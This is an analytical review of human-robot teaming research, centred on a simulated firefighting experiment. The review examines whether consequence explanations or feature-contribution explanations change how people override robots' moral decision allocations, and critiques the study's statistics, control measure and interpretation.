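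Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who had not. The advantage for saliency maps was not significant at the usual level.

The two displays also helped people notice different things. The agent had learned to expect penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The saliency maps seemed to help people see that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen them.

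More information did not always help people predict the agent. For three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some of them tried to account for everything on the screen when a simpler rule would have given the right answer.

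Other tests suggest that saliency maps are a weak form of feature display. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from maps that highlighted important objects and from ordinary screenshots. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that the explanations researchers derive from such maps are often subjective and impossible to disprove. The robot's SHAP bars are more precise, because each has a name, a direction and a size, so the advantage of reward bars over saliency maps may not extend to SHAP bars.

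Amitai and colleagues compared two ways of showing outcomes, their videos and a set of reward bars. Participants watched agents drive simulated cars on a highway and had to work out what each agent was rewarded more for, such as high speed or changing lanes. In the first study, with 115 people after exclusions, the average share of correct answers was 42 per cent with the videos, 45 per cent with the reward bars and 64 per cent with both. People who saw the agents drive with no explanation averaged 31 per cent. A second study with 49 people had similar results.

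In that second study, 57 per cent of participants ranked the videos first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last, although the combination had helped them most. A fire brigade that asked its officers which display they liked would therefore risk choosing the less informative one. Similarly, the 82 people in van der Waa and colleagues' pilot study tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information, but the study did not test whether these explanations improved their understanding.

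It is also unclear whether a display should show only the differences between the options. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete explanations of an agent's behaviour with contrastive ones, which describe it by comparing it with a policy the reader already knows. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. This is some reason to show all the results of both options in the rescue, including those they share, such as the high chance in fire B that the victim will die.

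In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain a car's behaviour in short animated scenes. They wrote mechanistic explanations (what influenced the car), purpose-based ones (why it took these actions to reach its goal) and counterfactual ones (what changes to the scene would have made it act differently). Another 382 people rated the mechanistic and purpose-based explanations slightly better than the counterfactual ones, but there was little difference in trust.

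The instructions for the counterfactual explanations were to change the scene, so this is not evidence against consequence explanations. "If no pedestrians had been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause of the action, whereas "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" changes the action and gives the consequence. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that the consequence explanation also conveys the car's purpose. Raters tended to give an explanation a higher quality rating the more they thought it referred to the car's goals or intentions, and this perception predicted quality ratings better than any other feature the study measured.

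People may therefore like consequence explanations partly because they suggest a purpose. This would be a reason for caution with Verhagen and colleagues' robots. An officer who reads that holding the crew back could lead to the victim's death may find the explanation satisfying because the robot seems to be trying to save the victim, although its rating formula contains no such aim.

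## The firefighting experiment that compared the two

Verhagen and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in a simulated fire, where participants supervised a robot that assigned moral decisions either to itself or to them. They tested whether the type of explanation changes how much people trust the robot, how often they overrule it and how much control they have over it. The researchers also varied how many decisions the robot kept. They registered eight hypotheses before collecting data, so readers can check which results they had predicted.

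The 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Of these, 51 were between 25 and 34 years old, and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. One group received consequence explanations, another received feature-contribution explanations, and a baseline group received neither. Everyone worked with two robots, one more autonomous than the other, in an order that varied from person to person. Because each person worked with both robots but was in only one explanation group, differences between the robots are easier to detect than differences between the explanations.

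### The task

Participants saw the burning building from above, as a simple grid with 14 offices. A robot called Brutus or Titus searched the offices, and participants supervised it with buttons and a message window. The building would collapse after 150 simulated minutes. Each of these lasted six seconds, so a task took at most a quarter of an hour. Four kinds of decision came up:

- Whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire. Participants faced this four times, at intervals of 20 simulated minutes.
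- Whether to extinguish or evacuate first when the robot found mildly injured victims in a burning office. If the team extinguished first, falling iron sometimes blocked the exit. If it evacuated first, the fire sometimes spread.
- Whether to send in firefighters to locate the fire source. This came up once, after 30 minutes.
- Whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim.

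Mistakes had milder consequences in the simulation than they would in a real fire. Firefighters always turned back if conditions were too dangerous, so a wrong decision to send them in did not kill them. Both robots also followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible, so a participant who did not intervene could expect sensible decisions.

### Who gets a decision rated 4.49

Each robot made a decision itself unless it rated the decision's moral sensitivity above a threshold. To choose the thresholds, Verhagen and colleagues used their survey of 54 people, who had also rated how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). In a regression, predicted comfort turned negative at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold, then gave the less autonomous robot a threshold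 of 3.5 and the more autonomous one a threshold of 5.0.

For the rescue rated 4.49, the less autonomous robot leaves the decision to the participant, because the rating is above its threshold of 3.5. The more autonomous robot keeps the decision, because the rating is below its threshold of 5.0. But the rating is also above 4.2, so by the researchers' standard the participant should take over. An explanation could matter most in this situation.

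Such cases were common. The less autonomous robot left 70.62 per cent of decisions to participants, compared with 18.58 per cent for the more autonomous one. If both robots met similar situations, about half of all decisions had ratings between the two thresholds. In the rescue formula, for example, a hot building with the victim far from the fire source is rated above 5.0 only when fewer than about 29 minutes remain. The building became that hot with 50 minutes left, so the more autonomous robot made these rescue decisions itself for roughly the next 20 simulated minutes, while the less autonomous robot left them all to the participant.

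### What each group saw

All three groups could see the features of the situation, the two options, the robot's rating and who would decide, so the robot was fairly transparent even to the baseline group.

Verhagen and colleagues made the feature-contribution and consequence displays look as similar as possible. They wrote the consequence texts by hand, so the experiment tested how well-prepared texts affect people, but not whether an agent could produce such texts itself or what would happen if some of them were wrong.

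### Measuring trust and agreement

After each task, participants rated the robot from 0 to 7 on 16 words or short phrases. Eight, such as "competent" and "reliable", measured capacity trust, and the other eight, such as "ethical" and "sincere", measured moral trust. Participants could also mark a word as not fitting.

The researchers measured agreement in two ways. Participants rated two statements about whether they agreed with the robot's allocations and felt comfortable with them. The software also recorded the agreement rate, the share of allocations that the participant did not override. This rate falls both when participants take a decision away from the robot and when they hand one back to it, so the researchers also analysed takeovers separately.

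Verhagen and colleagues treat the agreement rate as a behavioural measure of meaningful human control, because overriding the robot shows that a person is not just complying. However, someone who checks every allocation and finds nothing wrong has the same 100 per cent agreement rate as someone who accepts them all without paying attention. A lower rate is an improvement only if people override the allocations that are wrong.

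### The control score and its origin

For a fuller measure, the researchers combined five components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Component | Measurement |
|---|---|
| a. Experienced control | Seven survey statements on matters such as time pressure and discomfort with decisions |
| b. Involvement | Quiz questions about the fire, which participants answered during two pauses in each task |
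| c. Understanding of the robot | Quiz questions about the robot, also during the pauses |
| d. Interaction with the robot | Share of allocations that the participant handled correctly, judged by the thresholds |
| e. Understanding of moral responsibility | Two ratings of how morally responsible the participant and the robot were for bad results |

The control score is the lowest of the five:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

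Suppose a participant scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 on the five components. Her control score is the lowest of these, 0.4, which is her score for interaction. If she took over more of the right decisions and raised her interaction score to 0.9, her control score would rise only to 0.5, her score for understanding the robot. Using the minimum prevents strength in one component from making up for weakness in another.

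This method adapts the cascade approach, which Calvert and others developed for automated driving before Calvert proposed a more general framework. It assesses only tracing, the condition that a system's behaviour is connected to a person who understands it and is responsible for it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, discussed the approach with five experts on meaningful human control from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. Most found it valuable but imperfect, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing.

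The experts were sceptical about relying on the final score. They rejected a cut-off for sufficient control, and all agreed that combining the components loses information. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate this with two operators. An overloaded operator has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 on the four steps of the original approach, and an inexperienced operator has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but may be easier to help, because her only problem is interacting with the robot. The inexperienced operator may also have a poor understanding of the robot and of her responsibility.

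Two of the experts also thought that failing to intervene when necessary matters much more than intervening unnecessarily. All five considered misses caused by overload a sign that meaningful control was lacking, and they wanted to know why an operator had missed something before judging how much control she had. Verhagen and colleagues therefore proposed pausing a simulation for quiz questions, recording how operators respond to the robot's allocations, and interviewing them afterwards. This proposal is based on one 90-minute discussion coded by a single researcher, and it has not been validated.

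The 2025 experiment follows much of the proposal, but three of its components are questionable. The interaction component counts unnecessary takeovers as errors, although the experts had considered them fairly unimportant. The less autonomous robot kept only decisions rated 3.5 or lower, so taking over any of its decisions or handing any decision back counts as an error, and a participant could get a perfect interaction score by never overriding it. Someone who never intervened with the more autonomous robot would miss every decision rated between 4.2 and 5.0. The less autonomous robot therefore has an advantage in the control score before anyone sees an explanation.

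About half of the quiz questions on the robot asked which victim it had found in which office. A participant could forget where an injured woman was and still understand how the robot assigns decisions. To measure moral responsibility, the researchers averaged participants' ratings of their own responsibility with their ratings of the robot's, and they do not mention reverse-scoring the robot rating. Without that step, someone who held only the robot responsible would get the same score as someone who held only themselves responsible.

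The experiment's closest measure of moral awareness is the responsibility component, but this measures how responsible participants felt. Verhagen and colleagues also report no comparison of this component between the three explanation groups, so any difference in moral awareness can only be inferred from other results.

### What the explanations changed

The scores were not normally distributed, so the researchers analysed the ranks of the scores instead. The table gives the results for the five outcomes. F compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected by chance, and p is the probability of differences at least this large if there were no effect.

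| Outcome | Effect of explanation type | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | None found (F = 1.39, p = 0.25) | None found (F = 0.89, p = 0.34) |
| Moral trust | None found (F = 1.36, p = 0.26) | Higher with the less autonomous robot (F = 9.32, p < 0.005) |
| Stated agreement | None found (F = 0.23) | Higher with the less autonomous robot (F = 7.64, p < 0.01) |
| Agreement rate | Lower with consequences (F = 3.81, p < 0.05) | Higher with the less autonomous robot (F = 28.63, p < 0.0001) |
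| Control score | None found (F = 1.76, p = 0.17) | Higher with the less autonomous robot (F = 4.98, p < 0.05) |

Explanation type affected only the agreement rate. Each participant had two agreement rates, one for each robot, and all 144 rates were ranked together. The average rank was 59.0 in the consequence group, 78.1 in the feature-contribution group and 80.3 in the baseline group, compared with 72.5 overall. The consequence group differed significantly from both of the others. The feature-contribution group was close to the baseline, so seeing what had moved the rating apparently did little to change how often people overrode the robot.

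The takeovers followed the same pattern. Verhagen and colleagues compared how often each group took decisions over, handed them back or left the allocation alone. The consequence group took over more decisions than expected (residual 3.85), and the baseline group took over fewer (residual −2.26). A residual is the difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the square root of the expected count. If 60 takeovers had been expected, a residual of 3.85 would mean about 90.

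With the more autonomous robot, the consequence group's takeovers increased once moral sensitivity exceeded 4.1, while the other two groups' did not. This would be encouraging, because people should take over more decisions as moral weight increases, but the evidence is a graph with no statistical test of the trend. Each point on the graph represents only about 25 decisions on average, so one more takeover would raise it by about four percentage points.

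The points on the graph may also differ in ways other than moral sensitivity. When the number of victims is unknown, the choice between searching and fighting the fire rates between about 4.2 and 4.8 for most of the task. When the team knows that there are several victims, the decision to look for the fire source after 30 minutes rates 4.44. The takeovers above 4.1 could therefore partly reflect which decisions fell in that range and how the researchers worded their consequences.

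### Predictions that failed

The results confirmed two of the eight hypotheses, partly confirmed two and did not support four. Moral trust and the control score were higher with the less autonomous robot, as Verhagen and colleagues predicted. They also expected higher capacity trust in that robot but found no difference.

The researchers had also expected consequence explanations to lower both capacity trust and moral trust in the more autonomous robot, because they thought the other displays might lead people to trust it too much. They had expected consequence explanations to raise the control score as well. None of these effects appeared. People who read about consequences overrode the robot more often, but they did not report significantly less trust in it or less agreement with its allocations.

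The two partly confirmed hypotheses were about agreement. One predicted that consequences would lower agreement with the more autonomous robot. The other predicted that people who saw consequences would agree less with the more autonomous robot than with the less autonomous one. Both differences appeared, but more generally than predicted. Consequences lowered the agreement rate across the two robots, and people agreed less with the more autonomous robot whichever explanation they saw. There was no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on the robot (p = 0.22).

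### How large and how certain the effect is

The association between explanation type and what people did with an allocation was small. Verhagen and colleagues report a Cramer's V of 0.086, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. They do not state how many decisions this covers, but the number follows from their test statistic of 27.90. For a table with three explanations and three kinds of behaviour,

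V = √(χ² / 2N), so N = 27.90 / (2 × 0.086²) ≈ 1,890

This is about 26 decisions per person. The robot had already assigned many of them to the participant, so the participant could not take them over. The association would probably be somewhat stronger among the roughly 1,050 decisions that the robots kept, but V is not evidence that consequence explanations greatly changed how people supervised the robots.

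The test also treats all 1,890 decisions as independent, although they came from only 72 people. A few people in the consequence group who like to be in charge could produce much of the difference by taking over many decisions. The p-value below 0.0001 is therefore too low. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person were 0.1, with 26 decisions each, a standard correction would divide the test statistic by 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5. The statistic would fall from 27.90 to about 8.0 and p would rise to about 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The real correlation could be lower or higher.

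The analysis of agreement rates is better evidence, because it uses one rate per person for each robot and accounts for both rates coming from the same person. Its p-value is much less impressive, though. The researchers report only that it is below 0.05, and the F value implies about 0.02. Correcting for the three comparisons between pairs of groups would leave the differences between the consequence group and the others close to the significance threshold. The researchers also tested whether explanation type affected five outcomes. If it affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The finding is more credible because Verhagen and colleagues had predicted that consequence explanations would lead to lower agreement, at least for the more autonomous robot. The effect is plausible, but it needs to be replicated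 with more people.

Despite this effect, participants left the robot many decisions that, by the researchers' standard, they should have made themselves. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision rated 4.2 or higher, participants across all three explanation groups took over only 27 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The remaining 73 per cent would count as overreliance if 4.2 is the right threshold. Providing an override button and an explanation fell far short of returning most of these decisions to a person.

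The extra takeovers did not measurably change how many victims were rescued either. Participants rescued between 82 and 100 per cent of the victims, and most rescued all of them. The rescue rate did not differ significantly between explanations or robots. Because nearly everyone succeeded, the number of rescues cannot show whether people made better decisions than the robot would have. It does suggest that the extra takeovers did no great harm in this task.

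### Why the control score did not move

The control score's design helps explain why more takeovers did not raise it. Understanding of the robot was the lowest component in 39 per cent of cases, while experienced control and involvement were each the lowest in 19 per cent. Interaction with the robot, the only component that directly records takeovers, was the lowest in 10 per cent. In most other cases, a participant could have handled every allocation correctly without raising their control score.

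The consequence group had a different pattern of weaknesses. Interaction was the lowest component in 4 per cent of its cases, compared with 10 per cent for feature contributions and 16 per cent for the baseline. Experienced control, which includes time pressure and difficulty keeping an overview, was the lowest in 24 per cent of its cases, compared with about 16 or 17 per cent in the other groups. Verhagen and colleagues think taking over more decisions made the task more demanding, and they expect training to help. That interpretation is reasonable, but the percentages show only how often each component was the lowest. Each component's average by group would show whether interaction had improved or the demands had increased, and would fit the experts' advice better.

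### The effect of autonomy

The number of decisions the robot kept for itself had more consistent effects than the way it explained them. Average moral trust was 5.81 out of 7 for the less autonomous robot and 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Capacity trust was 5.92 and 5.65 respectively, but this difference was not significant. Trust in both robots was high, which may have left little room for explanations to change it. Negrila drew a similar conclusion in *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, based on a student experiment in which trust was already good with the basic display.

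Participants reported more agreement with the less autonomous robot and overrode it less often. This is partly to be expected, since it made only light decisions itself and gave people less reason to take over. The average control score was 51 per cent for this robot and 47 per cent for the other. Some of this small difference could come from the scoring rule, which rewards leaving the less autonomous robot alone. Interaction was the lowest component in 1 per cent of cases with the less autonomous robot and 19 per cent with the more autonomous one.

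Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the robot more autonomy. But only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one gave them nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either robot, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The preference is suggestive, but the lower agreement with the more autonomous robot is stronger evidence for their conclusion. Almost half of the participants did not notice such a large change in who made the decisions, which is also worrying for human control.

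### The sample and the threshold

Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was narrow in age and education, but say it was balanced by gender and varied in traits that matter for moral decisions: willingness to take risks, trust in technology and utilitarian attitudes. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these traits, which makes it less likely that the traits caused the results. But the variation was modest. The middle half of participants spanned only one point on the nine-point risk scale.

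The researchers also argue that meeting participants in person kept them engaged, which online studies often fail to do, but made a larger sample impractical. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a controlled comparison, but students and acquaintances are still no substitute for fire officers. An experienced officer already knows that a building can collapse on a crew, so she might learn less from a list of consequences. She might also be more willing to overrule a robot. In his thesis, Verhagen adds that his studies mostly used simplified agents and single interactions of 10 to 15 minutes, and he calls for tests with domain experts in realistic conditions. An effect that appears in the first 15 minutes might fade once a supervisor has read similar warnings many times.

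Verhagen and colleagues concede that no objective standard determines when a robot should hand a moral decision to a person. They defend their threshold of 4.2 by noting that it came from people's comfort ratings and that takeovers in the consequence group rose from about that value. They think a different threshold would hardly change the results, because they used 4.2 only to calculate correct behaviour.

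This is true of the main finding, since the agreement rate does not depend on the 4.2 threshold, but it is less true of the claim that people took over only 27 per cent of the decisions they should have. A higher threshold would exclude some of those decisions, and participants who left a decision rated 4.3 to the robot may have disagreed with the survey respondents about where to draw the line. Comfort is also an imperfect guide to who ought to decide, because people could be comfortable with a robot making a decision that they have a duty to make themselves.

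### The reasons people gave

After the tasks, the researchers interviewed 22 of the 72 participants about why they had or had not intervened. Those who had left decisions to the robot mostly explained that they trusted it and found it competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanation they had seen. The reasons for takeovers varied more between the groups:

| Reason for takeovers | Baseline | Feature contributions | Consequences |
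|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The robot's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Human control and responsibility | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Verhagen and colleagues cite how often people mentioned control and responsibility as support for their view that consequences remind people of their responsibility. The consequence group gave such reasons noticeably more often than the baseline group, but only once more than the feature-contribution group (five times compared with four). Explanations may have made people think about responsibility, but with so few interviews, this small difference does not show that consequences did so better than feature contributions.

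One participant in the consequence group took over a decision because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". They had clearly thought about who ought to decide, which is part of moral awareness. But they cited the moral sensitivity of the situation, which the robot displayed to all three groups, and did not mention what might happen to the victim or the crew.

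## Why consequences might raise moral awareness

People who saw the possible consequences of each option overruled the robot more often, and Verhagen and colleagues conclude that such explanations raise moral awareness. They had expected this because a display of good and bad results fits utilitarianism, the theory that judges actions by their results. The fit with a moral theory does not explain why a supervisor would behave differently, but their discussion also offers a psychological reason. The display may remind people that it is up to them to make sure things turn out well. For the rescue decision, the full chain would be:

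1. The officer reads that the victim could die and that the building could collapse on the crew.
2. She recognises that the decision is a moral one.
3. She realises that she could prevent the harm and will have to answer for it if she doesn't.
4. She takes the decision away from the robot.

### What the experiment recorded

The software recorded the takeovers. The lists were on the screen, but Verhagen and colleagues report no check on whether people read them. The researchers inferred that participants recognised a moral issue and saw themselves as answerable for it.

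The 22 interviews are the only direct evidence of what people were thinking. People who had seen consequences mentioned the robot's capability and alignment as often as human control and responsibility. The interviews therefore fit equally well with consequences raising people's moral awareness or making them doubt the robot, although their trust ratings were not significantly lower.

A participant in the baseline group explained a takeover by saying that they judged each situation independently because "I did not understand how the sensitivity was calculated". Verhagen and colleagues later suggest that this person may have understood too little to intervene with confidence. But the participant was explaining why they intervened, so poor understanding can lead to takeovers as well as prevent them.

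The number of takeovers also cannot show at which step people dropped out. Suppose 100 people see the list. Of these, 80 read it properly, 56 recognise a moral issue, 28 also see that they are responsible for the result, and 17 take the decision over. An experimenter would count 17 takeovers although 28 people were morally aware. The other 11 may have understood what was at stake and trusted the robot to decide well. Other people might take over without ever thinking about the victim.

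Some of the data needed for a better check already exist. After each task, participants rated how responsible they felt for the well-being of the victims and firefighters, and how morally responsible they held themselves for bad results. Verhagen and colleagues used these answers only as parts of larger scores, but comparing the three groups on each answer would be easy. Felt responsibility is not the same as moral awareness, but if the consequence group felt no more responsible than the others, responsibility would be a less likely reason for the extra takeovers.

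### Moral intensity

Psychologists have studied the step from seeing harm to recognising a moral issue for decades, mostly in business. In 1991, the management scholar Thomas Jones complained that existing models of ethical decisions could not distinguish releasing a dangerous product from pilfering office supplies. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* quotes his answer, which is that ethical decision making is "issue-contingent". It depends on characteristics of the issue itself, which he called its moral intensity. There are six of them:

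- Magnitude of consequences is the total harm or benefit. Injuring 1,000 people has a greater magnitude than injuring 10 people in the same way.
- Social consensus is how far people agree that an act is good or bad.
- Probability of effect is how likely the act is to cause the expected harm or benefit.
- Temporal immediacy is how soon the results will follow.
- Proximity is how close the decision maker feels to the people affected.
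- Concentration of effect is higher when the same total harm falls on fewer people.

Jones connected these characteristics to Rest's four components of ethical action, so a more intense issue should be easier to recognise as a moral one. In theory, the rescue is very intense because one or more people could die within half an hour and the officer may know the crew personally.

The evidence supports part of this theory. In *Moral Intensity*, Kusyk and Schwartz (2025) reviewed 125 empirical papers and sorted them by the effect of each characteristic on awareness, judgement, intention and behaviour. Only magnitude of consequences and social consensus had a consistent positive association with ethical decision making. The association was moderate for immediacy, concentration and probability, and weak for proximity. They call the results of three decades of research equivocal and question whether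 the concept of moral intensity makes sense in its current form.

This moderately supports consequence explanations, because a list of possible deaths and injuries conveys magnitude better than it conveys the other characteristics. However, research on moral intensity usually compares a more serious issue with a less serious one, whereas Verhagen and colleagues kept the fires the same for all groups and varied only whether the robot displayed the consequences. A greater harm could make people more aware of a moral issue even if a written reminder of that harm had no effect. The reminder can help only if people would otherwise overlook or underestimate the harm.

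Consequence explanations might raise moral awareness by helping people perceive how serious a situation is. In research with written scenarios, people often perceive an issue's intensity differently from how the researchers intended. In the firefighting experiment, all participants could see the robot's rating of moral sensitivity, but only the consequence group seemed to take over more decisions as the rating rose above 4.1. If that pattern is real, a sentence about a collapsing building may make people see a situation as serious when a number from 0 to 6 does not.

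Most of this research concerns people deciding what to do themselves, but the officer is watching a robot decide. *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing* is closer to her situation because it examined people who observe misconduct and must decide whether to report it. It found mixed support for Jones's theory. Some characteristics mattered more than others, and those that predicted people's judgements differed from those that predicted their intentions to report. So even if a consequence list makes the officer see that a decision is morally serious, something else may determine whether she steps in.

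More harm does not always lead to better conduct. *Immoral Entrenchment* (2022) describes how crises can have the opposite effect in companies. Its example is the toy maker Fisher-Price, which waited until 30 babies had died before recalling its Rock'n Play Sleeper in 2019. The analogy with a fire is loose, because the company had a past decision to defend and the officer may not. But if she has already left several decisions to the robot, she also has something to defend, and bad news about the latest one might make her reluctant to admit that she should have stepped in earlier.

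It also matters whether people predict consequences for themselves. Researchers who study ethical decisions treat this forecasting as part of making sense of a problem. Fichtel, Gujar and colleagues, in *Looking around and looking ahead*, note that only a few studies have considered how forecasting might interact with features of the issue, such as the size of its consequences. A consequence explanation gives the officer part of the forecast. This could free her to think about what matters most, or she could consider only the listed consequences and overlook people the list omits.

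### How people avoid seeing harm

The psychologist Albert Bandura asked how ordinary people manage to do harm without feeling guilty. In his theory, people mostly refrain from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it. This restraint weakens when they fail to connect their own conduct with the harm, for example because they ignore or play down the consequences or see someone else as responsible. Bandura called this moral disengagement.

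*An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* notes that well-meaning people can behave unethically without being aware of it. Researchers use the term "ethical fading" for cases where people lose sight of the moral side of a decision. A display of temperatures and minutes could encourage this by making the rescue look like a technical problem. However, the experiment provides no evidence that it did, since people who saw feature contributions overrode the robot about as often as the baseline group.

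When a robot keeps the rescue decision, the officer can easily disengage in two ways. She can overlook the consequences, because she sees a rating instead of a trapped person, and she can hold the robot responsible, because it decides. A list of consequences makes the harm much harder to overlook, but it does nothing to stop her from holding the robot responsible, even after she reads that the victim may die.

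Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that when an AI agent has many users, responsibility can become so diffuse that no one feels morally engaged, especially if people overestimate the agent's autonomy. They therefore ask for explicit links between what the agent does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A list of possible consequences doesn't provide such a link because it doesn't mention who is responsible. A separate line stating that the officer is responsible for decisions she leaves to the robot would address the problem more directly.

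Some people may also need less help than others to notice a moral issue. Managers who think mainly about results tend to recognise one only when there is harm, while managers who think in terms of rules recognise both harm and broken norms. A list of harms should therefore help both groups notice a moral issue, but they would not learn from it that sending in a firefighter who had refused to go might violate his rights.

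### What a responsible person needs to know

Besides the psychological case, which depends on how people react, there is a philosophical argument for showing consequences, based on what someone must know to be responsible. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. On their account, a person is directly responsible for an action only if they know, or are at least "in a position to be aware" of, such things as the nature of the action, its likely results, its moral significance and the alternatives. In their example, someone turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. The person who turned on the light caused the death but is not directly responsible for it.

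Baum and colleagues add that people are responsible for an action under a particular description. In their main example, a manager who follows a biased system's recommendation to reject a job applicant may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Similarly, an officer who doesn't intervene might be responsible for leaving a decision to the robot but not for leaving a man to die, if she couldn't have known that this was likely. Once she has read that holding the crew back could kill him, she would find it much harder to claim that she was only following the allocation.

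Their argument is mainly about a person in the loop, who makes the final decision after receiving a recommendation. They say a modified version applies to many people on the loop, such as the officer.

A feature bar would give her little of the required knowledge. In the firefighting experiment, every group could already see who would decide and what the two options were, so the bars added nothing about these. They showed that the temperature had raised the rating of moral sensitivity, which is at most a clue to why the decision is morally significant, and they contained nothing about probable consequences. The consequence list named the possible results of each option and, by mentioning deaths and injuries, made the moral significance fairly obvious. If it omitted how probable each result was, however, it still did not provide all the required knowledge.

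Neither display shows the probable consequences of not intervening, either. If the officer doesn't intervene, the consequences depend on which option the robot chooses. If the robot would send the crew in and she would do the same, taking over changes nothing. To know what will probably happen if she doesn't intervene, she needs both the list of results and a prediction of the robot's choice.

Feature contributions can help with the second of these needs, and with other kinds of knowledge too. Baum and colleagues discuss a person who has information that the system lacks and who would make a much better decision if she could combine it with the system's information. Suppose the officer has heard over the radio that fallen iron is blocking the corridor. The bars would show her that the robot's rating does not account for the blockage, and she could correct for it. A consequence list written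 for a clear corridor might mislead her. Baum and colleagues recommend explanations that give reasons, so they are not endorsing consequence lists.

The words "in a position to be aware" also limit what the argument can prove. An officer who has the list in front of her but never looks at it could still be responsible, because she could easily have known what it said. A brigade could therefore make its officers more responsible by adding a display, without making any of them more morally aware. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that consequences probably fulfil the epistemic condition better than the other displays. That seems right, but it concerns the information people received, and other evidence would be needed to show that consequences changed what people noticed.

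### Other reasons for the takeovers

The consequence and feature displays looked similar but differed in several ways, and most of these differences could cause takeovers without raising moral awareness.

The bars explained the robot's rating, while the lists described the team's options. Someone who reads an explanation of the rating may consider whether the rating is right and, if it seems reasonable, leave the decision with whoever already has it. But someone who reads about the options has already begun to make the decision and may simply want to finish it. The same might happen with a choice of no moral importance, such as which of two empty offices to search first.

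The lists also contained more new information than the bars. All groups could already see the features of the fire, so the bars added only the features' weights. Verhagen and colleagues wrote the lists from their own knowledge of the simulation, and people who learned from the lists what could go wrong may have taken over because they felt competent to decide. The researchers could check their quiz results for signs of this. Several questions asked what the team should do in a given situation, and if the consequence group answered these better than the others, its members had probably learned more about firefighting. Equal scores would be only weak evidence against this explanation, because each pause included just four questions about the fire.

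A side-by-side comparison might itself make people realise that there is a real choice to make, because it shows that both options have advantages and drawbacks. Before seeing it, they may have assumed that the robot would do the obvious thing. This could happen as easily when the drawbacks involve water and equipment as when they involve lives.

The lists may also have worried people. A line about a crew trapped by a collapse is alarming even if a collapse is very unlikely, and taking over is one way to relieve the discomfort. The measure of experienced control includes a question about discomfort, and low scores on this measure limited the overall control score more often in the consequence group. This fits the explanation, but the extra work of making more decisions could explain the result just as well. As with felt responsibility, comparing the groups on the discomfort question alone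 would be more informative.

People may also worry about themselves. Devitt (2022), writing about military targeting, calls an action reckless when a person can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, and negligent when they don't consider probable harm. A supervisor who has seen a list of possible deaths can no longer claim she didn't foresee them, and she may take over to protect herself from blame. She would then know that she is answerable but care little about the victim.

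Worry and moral awareness can overlap. Some psychologists include an emotional response in their definition of moral awareness, and it is appropriate to feel concern for the victim when thinking about his death. The two can be distinguished by which decisions people take over from the AI. People who understand what is at stake should take over the weighty decisions, while people who are generally anxious should take over more decisions of every kind.

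The firefighting results are mixed on this point. The consequence group took over more decisions with both robots and at most levels of moral sensitivity, which looks like a general tendency to intervene. However, the difference was modest with the less autonomous robot. With the more autonomous robot, the rise above a moral sensitivity of 4.1 looks more like discernment, though it was not tested.

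### An experiment to separate the explanations

A new experiment could use the same simulated fires and assign people at random to six displays:

| Display | Content added to the basic information |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Feature contributions | Bars for each feature |
| Consequences | Possible good and bad results of each option for the people involved |
| Both | Bars and consequences |
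| Practical comparison | Costs and benefits of each option in time, water and equipment |
| Reminder | One sentence stating that the participant answers for what happens to the people in the building |

The practical comparison would match the consequence list in length, layout and number of new facts. If it produced just as many takeovers, the subject, the new information or the layout would be enough to explain the effect. If it produced no more than the baseline, most of the effect would have to come from the mention of people's welfare. The comparison could never be perfectly neutral, because time and water affect lives in a fire, so the researchers would also need to know whether participants made that connection.

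The reminder would test the role of moral awareness without adding facts about the fire or making any comparison. If moral awareness leads people to take over, and the reminder raises it, the reminder should also produce takeovers. Including a group that sees both consequences and bars would show whether the bars weaken the effect of consequences, perhaps by making the robot's allocation look well reasoned or by taking up time. Time could matter, because people with two displays ran out of time more often than others in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game.

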